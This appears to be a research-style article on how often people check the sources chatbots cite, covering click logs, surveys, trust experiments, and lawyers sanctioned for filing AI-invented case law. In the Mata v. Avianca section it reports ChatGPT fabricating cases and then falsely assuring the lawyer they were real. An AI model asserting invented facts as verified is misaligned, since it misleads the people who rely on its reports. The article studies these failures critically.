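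Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, and they may have known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Still, they were asked to judge accuracy and mostly did so without opening anything. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), an experiment with 394 people, also found that users preferred hovering to clicking. They hovered much more when sources were more visible, but clicked infrequently in all four layouts.

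Even people using an AI research assistant seldom opened the papers cited in its reports. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports with citations in answer to scientific questions. Users clicked through to a cited paper's page from about 4% to 5.5% of these reports. Asta's other tool lists papers on a topic, and users opened a paper from at least 15% of those lists.

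Part of the explanation is that Asta lets users check a claim without leaving the report. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper that support the claim. Clicks on this evidence were 27% more common on a user's fourth query than on the first, which Haddad and colleagues interpret as users discovering that they can verify claims. However, less interested users may have stopped before their fourth query, which would raise the rate even if the remaining users had learned nothing new.

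Asta's users were also more likely to open a paper from a report that an AI judge rated as high quality (a 5.5% click rate) than from one it rated as low quality (3.8%). One might expect the opposite if users clicked mainly because they doubted what they were reading.

### What users say

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, about a third of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives a figure of only 4% for chatbots across 27 countries and territories, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But the 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. As a share of those users, it is

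$$\frac{4\%}{9\%} \approx 44\%$$

Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true share could be from about 37% to 53%. The figure for all respondents is low mainly because few people get news from chatbots, and it doesn't show that chatbot news users ignore the sources.

The survey also asked people why they click. Among those who click through from chatbots, the most common reason was wanting more detail, which 51% gave, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that makes them look good.

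In a British study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The polling company Ipsos ran the study for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body whose members want more visitors from AI products.

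How the 34% figure compares with recorded behaviour depends on which links people meant. If they meant only the sources cited in the overview, it is far above the 1% of visits in which Chapekis and colleagues recorded a click on one. If they meant any media link on the page, it is not much higher than the 28% of searches that led to an outside click in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

In the Ipsos study, about a third of users felt no need to click through to a source they completely distrusted, and about a third felt no need if they completely trusted it. People in the second group treat a respected publisher's name as enough evidence, even though the cited article may not support the chatbot's answer.

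In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked about checking in general. In May 2025 they surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Thirty-nine said they never verified its responses, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 fell in between. The figure of 94.7% who verify "some (though not all) of the time" therefore combines people who check almost everything with people who hardly ever check.

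The survey also covered seven ways of checking a response, including looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources, comparing several chatbots, and talking to a friend or an expert. Looking online was the most common, followed by reviewing the AI's sources. On a five-point agreement scale, people averaged 3.41 for the statement that they often double-checked responses and 3.12 for the statement that they don't check unless something seems obviously false. These answers suggest that people check occasionally. An interviewee in the same research said she would click a source, but probably not "in a rush", because it would mean extra work.

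### How 44% of users can produce a click rate of 1%

A survey can count someone who has clicked only a few links as a frequent clicker, because "often" presumably means often when there is a link. Suppose 100 people each get 100 answers from a chatbot, and 6.8% of the answers have links, with an average of 9.5 links in each of those. Of the 10,000 answers, 680 have links, for a total of 6,460 links. Suppose also that 44 people truthfully say they often click, and the other 56 never do. The number of clicks then depends on what "often" means.

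| Click rate | "Often" = one click in half of linked answers | "Often" = one click in a fifth of them | Closest recorded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 44% | 44% | 26% of households in ten months, Shi and colleagues |
| Per answer with links | 22% | 9% | 4% to 5.5% of research reports, Haddad and colleagues |
| Per answer | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% of messages, Shi and colleagues |
| Per link | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.69% for one popular page, Goodwin |

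44% of users click often, but only about one answer in 100 leads to a click. Since the first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of answers, the gap between them doesn't by itself mean that the surveys and the logs contradict each other.

The recorded figures come from different products and different people, so the table can't establish what "often" means. The people in the Reuters survey used chatbots for news, and an answer about news may be more likely to have links than one about coursework. The assumption that everyone asks the same number of questions also matters. If the 44 who click asked 25 questions each and the other 56 asked 100 each, the share of linked answers with a click would fall from 22% to 8%, even if each person still clicked at the same rate.

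It isn't clear whether heavy users click less. In the Ipsos study, nearly 40% of people who used AI Mode every day said they finished their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of those who used it monthly. But people aged 25 to 34, who were among the heaviest users of chatbots, were also the most likely to say they would definitely need to click a media link.

### How much people overstate

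In the Comscore records for July 2025, 2,468 of the messages sent by 6,056 logged-in users were followed by a visit to an outside site. If each of those messages came from a different person, 41% of the users would have opened an outside site that month. The real share must be lower, because some people click repeatedly.

This is weaker evidence against the surveys than it seems. Those users sent an average of about 30 messages that month, so if 6.8% of the replies had links, the average user saw links about twice. Someone who truthfully reports opening half of the sources they are offered could easily have clicked none that month.

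Asta is a better test, because its reports are full of citations and a lack of links can't explain the low rate. If 44% of its users were frequent clickers and the rest never clicked, a rate of about 5% would mean that the frequent clickers opened a paper from only one report in nine, which few people would call "often". The excerpts in Asta explain some of the shortfall, and its users are not the people in the Reuters survey. Even so, some of those who say they often click are probably describing what they think they should do. The available data don't show whether they exaggerate slightly or several times over.

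### Checks that leave no click on a source

Separate searches could explain much of the remaining difference. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which included links and was wrong half the time. A button beside the answer opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

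Eighty-two participants consulted a non-AI website for all six questions, 54 for some, and 63 for none. The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. Anyone who saw only the clicks on those links would conclude that almost nobody checked, but 68% of participants visited an outside website at least once.

The share of people who check in daily life is probably lower, because the participants had just had a tutorial that included the search button, knew the extension was tracking them, and earned a small bonus for each question. But those conditions would also have encouraged people to open the chatbot's links, and they still preferred to search for themselves. Looking online was also more common than reviewing the AI's sources in the survey by Warren and colleagues.

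Participants were more likely to visit outside websites if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Visiting more outside websites did not predict a correct final answer, perhaps partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions for which ordinary search results were misleading.

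Outside the laboratory, the evidence on whether users check chatbots' answers with separate searches is indirect. Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households as they began to use ChatGPT regularly. The households had previously averaged 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks, they made about 9 more a week than expected from households that had not yet started using ChatGPT. Some of the extra searches may have been checks on ChatGPT's answers, although a new job or project could have led people to use both ChatGPT and search engines more. By weeks 20 to 30, the households were making about 14 fewer searches a week than expected. The records don't include the text of the searches, so a larger fall in searches for things that people now ask ChatGPT could hide a rise in checking. But any such checks were too few to keep the households' searching at its old level.

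Some people check without leaving the chatbot. Across 45 countries and territories in the Reuters survey, 33% of people who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was, and 42% had asked follow-up questions. Counts of outbound clicks don't include these exchanges. They can sometimes expose a mistake, but a follow-up question to the same chatbot may not bring in new evidence. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted additional AI tools were more likely to answer correctly overall, but when the original chatbot was wrong, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

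## Experiments on what source links do to users' answers

Most participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues ignored the chatbot's links, so the results show little about how useful the links are to someone who opens them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed people right and wrong AI answers, with and without sources, and recorded which answers people accepted.

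The 308 participants were US adults from the recruitment site Prolific. Each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and saw a reply to each from a fictional AI system called Theta. Kim and colleagues had prepared the replies in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of the replies were wrong, but participants did not know that and got no feedback. The right and wrong answers each came in four versions: the answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, randomly matched to the questions. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet.

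| Theta's reply | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they increased overreliance. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but the benefit was modest. Even with sources, people scored only slightly above the 50% they would have gotten by accepting every answer.

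The choice of questions partly explains the low scores. Kim and colleagues took them from children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the correct answers tended to be surprising. That is probably why people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were shown on their own.

The best version also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right with probability $a$, and people accept right answers at rate $r$ and wrong ones at rate $w$, their chance of ending up with the correct answer is

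$$P(\text{correct}) = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

With the rates in the table, sources alone give the best result when $a$ is below about 0.57, and sources with an explanation do better above that. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives users an accuracy of 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. They would score 90% by accepting everything, so most of their mistakes would come from rejecting true answers. This assumes they would behave the same way with a more reliable assistant, which they might not.

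### Brazil's share of South America's population

One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In the wrong version, Theta answered yes. The explanation gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under 50%. Anyone who received the explanation could therefore catch the mistake by dividing one number by the other, without opening a link.

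Participants who got only the answer and its sources saw one sentence answering yes and three web addresses: Worldometer's page on Brazil's population, World Population Review's page on South America, and Wikipedia's list of South American countries by population. To check the answer, they had to open at least one page, find the two figures and divide one by the other. Participants who got neither sources nor an explanation could only rely on memory.

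The wrong explanations for 3 of the 12 questions contradicted themselves in this way. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations, compared with 16.7% for wrong explanations without a contradiction. About 7 in 10 therefore still accepted the wrong answer when the text refuted it. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text and did not assign them at random, so the difference may partly reflect which questions had them.

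### What clicking was worth

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, 33 clicked in one task, 18 in two, 23 in three, and 45 in all four tasks that offered sources. Participants therefore clicked a source in 318 of 1,232 tasks (25.8%), and the 45 who always clicked account for more than half of those 318.

People were no more likely to open a source when Theta was wrong (25.0% of answers) than when it was right (26.6%). The wrong answers evidently lacked the kind of anomaly that, according to Gregor and Benbasat, makes users want an explanation.

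When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source were right 37.0% of the time and the others 24.2%, so most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer. One reason may be that the pages didn't always contain the fact they needed. For example, Theta wrongly answered that the Moon has had more human visitors than the deepest part of the Mariana Trench. Two of the three sources were about people who have walked on the Moon, so a reader who opened them could confirm that there were 12 but probably learned nothing about the trench. One participant complained that none of the sources for a question about gorillas mentioned gorillas.

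A few of the official answers are also debatable. According to the study, our eyes have more than a million moving parts, but this depends on counting things like light-sensitive cells as moving parts. A careful reader could check the sources and reasonably disagree.

The average gain from clicking depends on how many people click as well as on how much it helps them. If the whole difference between 37.0% and 24.2% were an effect of clicking, the gain averaged over everyone who saw a wrong answer with sources would be

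$$0.25 \times (37.0 - 24.2) = 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Clicking would have corrected about 3 in every 100 wrong answers. People spent an average of 2.11 minutes on tasks where they clicked, compared with 1.08 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The gain would be smaller at the click rates in the logs. Users of the research assistant Asta opened a paper from about 5% of its reports, and at that rate the same difference would yield about 0.6 points.

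The difference may not be causal, because participants chose whether to click. Someone who opens sources in every task probably also thinks harder about the questions, and might have done better even without links. But if people clicked mainly when they had no idea of the answer, and skipped the links when they already knew it, the true benefit of clicking would be larger than 12.8 points.

The experiment did randomly assign whether a reply had sources, and that comparison shows a larger effect. When Theta was wrong, people were right 27.4% of the time if the reply had sources and 19.5% if it did not, a gain of about 8 points. Taken at face value, clicking accounts for 3.2 of those points. The rest is the gap between people who had sources but didn't open them, who were right 24.2% of the time, and people who had no sources.

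Those people may have known more than average, and they may also have read the web addresses, which Theta displayed in full. For example, the address below the wrong reply about eyes contained the words "over 2 million working parts". The split between clicking and other causes is rough in any case, because with 616 answers on each side, chance could move the 8 points by 4 or 5 in either direction.

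### Why explanations and sources had opposite effects

An explanation comes from the same system as the answer and is written to support it. Kim and colleagues produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and usually got a fluent paragraph without contradictions. They report that the text was similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they just asked the question. A cited web page usually has a different author, who was not trying to defend Theta's answer. Kim and colleagues found that all the cited pages were real and tended to be accurate, even when the answer was wrong, so a page could contradict the answer above it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

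Explanations may also have made people less inclined to check. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. When a wrong answer had sources, people clicked a source in 27.9% of tasks without an explanation and 22.1% of tasks with one, though the overall effect of explanations on clicking was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

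These explanations were short justifications, not reasoning traces, which other experiments have tested. But users may not distinguish between the two. In a smaller, earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

### Why people clicked more often in the smaller study

Participants in the smaller study checked sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Those in the smaller study each spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud as they answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then went through the same questions again with a list of suggested follow-up prompts. Skipping a source is harder when a researcher is watching and you are describing everything you do. The online participants worked alone and typically finished in 15 minutes, and each click delayed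 them.

The two rates also measure checking under different conditions. ChatGPT usually gave sources only when participants asked for them, and one of the suggested prompts requested an explanation with sources. Many of the people who saw sources had therefore just asked for them, whereas Theta showed them without being asked. Sources were available in 47 of the 95 tasks, and participants checked them in 30 of those 47 (63.8%). That is 32% of all 95 tasks, which is much closer to the online figure.

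Checking may have worked better in this study, although the numbers are very small. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who checked sources reached the right answer in seven tasks and still accepted the wrong one in four.

### Trust in citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust when they are unrelated to the answer. Their 303 participants, also from Prolific, each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Of the participants who saw citations, 110 got pages that a Google search had found for the answer after GPT-4 wrote it, and the other 87 got random citations from earlier participants' questions.

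Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was well within chance. A regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics gave

$$\text{trust} = \text{baseline} + 0.394\,C - 0.268\,R$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer had any citation and $R$ is 1 if the citation was random. A relevant citation therefore went with an increase of 0.39 points, and a random one with an increase of 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13.

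Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The figure of 0.13 is weak support for this on its own, since both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09 and each person contributed ten ratings. But the way the citations were displayed makes the conclusion more plausible. Each was a number in brackets that showed a web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it, so people who never did this couldn't know that a citation was random.

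In this study, "checking" meant hovering over a citation, not clicking it. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once. If random citations had lowered ratings only for checked answers, those ratings would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to lower the average by 0.268. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so some of the apparent drop in ratings from random citations was probably a chance difference between the groups.

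Hovering is weak evidence of checking, because a mouse can cross a citation by accident. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. The people with five citations may have been more curious, or they may have crossed one by accident more often because there were more on the page. Hovering may also replace some clicks. In the 2025 experiment by He and Liu, people averaged 0.85 clicks when they had to expand a list of sources and 0.32 when hovering showed a preview.

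People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the data don't show whether doubt led people to check or whether seeing an irrelevant web address made them doubt the answer. Finding a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in later answers, so they seem to have treated it as a flaw in that answer rather than a reason to doubt the chatbot.

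Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that people who trusted AI results more also clicked more, although they spent less time on each task. Differences in why people use links could help explain the contrast with the previous study. Someone may open a link because they like an answer and want to read more, as Asta's users seem to have done, while someone who hovers over a citation may be looking for a reason to reject the answer.

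Li and Aral also have better evidence on invalid citations. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the text with reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or were broken or invented. Links raised trust, and invalid ones raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for three of the nine questions, on inflation, jobs and police oversight, but not for the one on vaccines. These results concern trust in the text and don't show that the links led people to believe something false.

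### Source labels that nobody could open

In June 2025, in an experiment separate from their survey, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a single exchange with a chatbot, so any sources could influence them only by their appearance. The exchange was about caring for a snake plant, solving a school physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw source icons below the answer, and others saw a confidence label, a confidence percentage or no label. Other versions put the confidence label in a speech bubble or combined source icons with confident or cautious wording.

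The labels made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.79 with source icons and 3.66 with a percentage, a gap that could be chance. Source icons produced more initial trust than percentages, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but ratings with a label were often no different from those without one. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while trust in right and wrong answers differed by almost two standard deviations.

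Before the reveal, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answers 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers it should have divided, and the wrong starting dose of the drug was five times too high. High-confidence labels made answers seem slightly more accurate (3.77, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence labels), but people who had seen them also lost more trust after the reveal.

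The screenshot was static and nobody could open a source, so this experiment did not test how well links work as evidence. It suggests that the appearance of links alone has only a small effect on trust. However, each person saw just one example and had no decision to make, and they may have paid less attention to the labels than someone who needed the answer.

### Evidence or a sign of credibility

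A source link can give users evidence for or against an answer, or it can just make the answer look well researched. In the first case, links should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, provided the cited pages are sound. In the second, links should make right and wrong answers equally convincing, and broken links should do this just as effectively as working ones.

The main support for the view that links work as evidence is that sources reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. If links had worked only as a sign of credibility, acceptance should have gone up. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for claims about data. The citations in that study led to a window with the analysis steps and results behind each claim. Compared with people who saw no explanation,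 those who saw citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Citations like these are easier to use than a link to a whole web page, because the user doesn't have to look for the relevant part.

Placing sources next to a chatbot's answers may also help. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays with a chatbot's help. As the number of citations rose, people who saw source cards in a sidebar scored better on an automated measure of critical thinking than people with other layouts. But everyone had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason to read the cards than most chatbot users do.

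The main support for the view that users treat links as a sign of credibility is Li and Aral's test of invalid references, since an invented source contains no evidence. Sources in Theta's replies had some of the same effect. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those final answers were wrong. It also raised their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag", but Theta was right equally often with and without links in this experiment.

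These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Warren and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues also recorded which answer people gave. Links can make most users a little more trusting and still save a few from a mistake. When the sources were real and mostly accurate, and a quarter of people clicked on them, links improved users' answers overall. If the sources were invented, users would lose the benefit of reading them but might still trust the answers more.

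That added trust could matter even if it doesn't directly lead people to accept more wrong answers. In the experiment with Theta, when a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Most of them had not opened any sources, though some had probably found what they needed there. Outside an experiment, someone reassured by a row of links may not do their own search, which was the kind of checking that Yazan and colleagues' participants preferred.

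Chatbots can also suggest that an answer has support without giving any link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed several hundred thousand chatbot answers from saved conversations, together with the user's next message. Of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% referred to an outside authority such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The second figure is probably too low, because saved conversations do not always preserve links. Users were more likely to question or dispute an answer, rather than move on without comment, when it invoked an authority, so such wording does not reliably stop people from asking for proof.

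## Lawyers who filed citations invented by chatbots

People in the experiments above lost little by accepting a wrong answer, but a lawyer who copies a chatbot's citations into a court filing risks a fine or a suspension. Lawyers also know how to look up a case. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing promises to have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Even so, American courts have dealt with hundreds of filings in which lawyers cited cases that don't exist or quoted sentences that no judge wrote.

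### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

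Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts. His firm subscribed to the legal database Fastcase, which gave it only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and took it for "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country, then agreed with him without citing any cases. He asked it to "provide case law in support", then for "specific holdings in federal cases", then for more cases. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions, most of which it had made up.

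One of these was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, cited as 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. That page belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a case from a different appeals court. The docket number ChatGPT gave for Varghese belongs to a third case, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it found no party named Varghese in electronic records going back to 2010. The citation had no link, but Schwartz told the court he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision.

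Schwartz did some checking and found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which may have made the others seem more credible. He testified that he also looked for the full text of Varghese and "couldn't find it". Castel could not tell whether this search came before the brief went to the court on 1 March 2023 or only before a later submission. When Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, Schwartz still assumed that ChatGPT had found them somewhere. He recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

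In April Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions, and Schwartz produced excerpts. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, Varghese, "gibberish". That excerpt began as a widow's claim over a death and turned into a man's complaint about being denied boarding.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he implied that the answer had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. In either version, ChatGPT's answer was not evidence that the cases existed, and a search of the databases it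 named would have shown whether they did.

Judge Castel found that Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client, Mata, and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He said the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases and found nothing, but continued to rely on it.

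### Delegation, deadlines and a trusted tool

After Mata, fewer lawyers could say they had no idea that chatbots invent cases. The decisions of 2026 describe other reasons for not checking.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns a lawyer appointed by a court to appeal a drug offender's sentence. He had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The brief cited real cases, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. It also said that the appeals court had reversed a tougher sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Because the cited cases existed, the lawyer could have caught these errors only by reading the decisions.

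The lawyer had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and said he was unfamiliar with the program. The judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They took him off the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

In a patent case against the retailer Overstock, five lawyers signed filings with false quotations and citations. The District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) describes how they divided the work. One of them, who was dealing with family medical emergencies, used AI for research and drafting and did not confirm the results. The lead lawyer never looked at the documents. The local lawyer in Kansas received the drafts on the day they were due, and the team did not ask for more time. He read the drafts in full but did not check the citations, because none of them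 "drew [his] attention" and he relied on the colleagues who wrote them.

One of the invented cases was Hockett v. City of Topeka. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had handled. Overstock's lawyers had already found the errors and listed them in a table. Robinson imposed fines of $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026).

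The invented quotations, like Theta's wrong answers, evidently did not look odd enough to make the local lawyer check them. Having several lawyers sign may also have made checking less likely, if each assumed that another had done it.

A lawyer may pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited one to the High Court, and that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search. According to the report, two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

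### More than 2,300 cases

The best-known record of such decisions is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. It had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material, meaning content that an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that AI was involved. The database is not meant to cover all fake citations, and an entry may record a warning instead of a punishment.

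Most entries concern people without a lawyer, who often have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries on 12 October, when there were 2,184. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Judges have made the same mistake, and an April 2026 tally in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) includes 16 of them.

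The total for all parties now seems to be falling, but the recent figures are incomplete. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Courts can also take months to rule. The lawyers in the Overstock case filed their briefs in July 2025, and Robinson ruled on them the following February. A drop in decisions this autumn may therefore reflect what lawyers filed months earlier.

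Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It found that GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57% of its legal citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version from mid-2024. But the newest models tested were from late 2025, and later ones may be more accurate.

### Why the count gives no rate of checking

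Every lawyer in the database failed to catch a false citation before filing it. Lawyers who look up a citation, find nothing and delete it leave no public trace, and neither do those whose false citations get past both the judge and the other side. In Farris, the judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI is also unknown, though it must be large. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) cites an industry report finding that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI on the job.

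A simple model shows how little the count reveals about checking. Let $N$ be the number of filings that lawyers draft with AI, $h$ the share of those drafts with a false citation, $c$ the share of these that lawyers correct before filing, and $d$ the probability that a court notices a remaining error and writes about it. The expected number of entries is

$$E = N \times h \times (1-c) \times d$$

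Only $E$ is known. If we take the 361 US entries for lawyers in 2026 and try two sets of invented values for $N$, $h$ and $d$, we get very different estimates of the share of bad drafts that lawyers corrected.

| | Widespread AI use | Limited AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI ($N$) | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Drafts with a false citation ($h$) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a court notices and writes about it ($d$) | 50% | 50% |
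| Implied share corrected before filing ($c$) | 99.3% | 28% |

The 361 entries don't show whether lawyers catch nearly every false citation or miss most of them. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about how many reach the courts, but a small number of known failures would not prove that most lawyers check their citations.

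### What courts and bar bodies require

Lawyers had a duty to check citations before chatbots existed, and most of the new rules explicitly apply that duty to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, tells lawyers to verify what AI produces and to supervise how their staff use it. In the passage Vaquill quotes, the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on" the tool and the task.

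*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports that judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from disclosure requirements to bans on AI-generated filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes two state proposals. California's bar wants its rule on honesty towards courts to say that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In Texas, anyone signing a filing would have to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule change that already requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

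Federal appeals courts have taken different approaches to making lawyers certify that they have checked AI output. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a general requirement and decided against it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit required certification from a single firm for two years, after fining its lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before the court for six months.

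Another declaration might not have helped in the cases above. LoDuca signed the Mata brief under penalty of perjury after checking it for "flow" and grammatical errors, but without reading any of the decisions it cited. By signing, all five lawyers in the Overstock case had made the promise that Rule 11 requires. A statement specifically about citations might still work better as a reminder, because it is harder to sign without thinking about whether anyone has looked them up.

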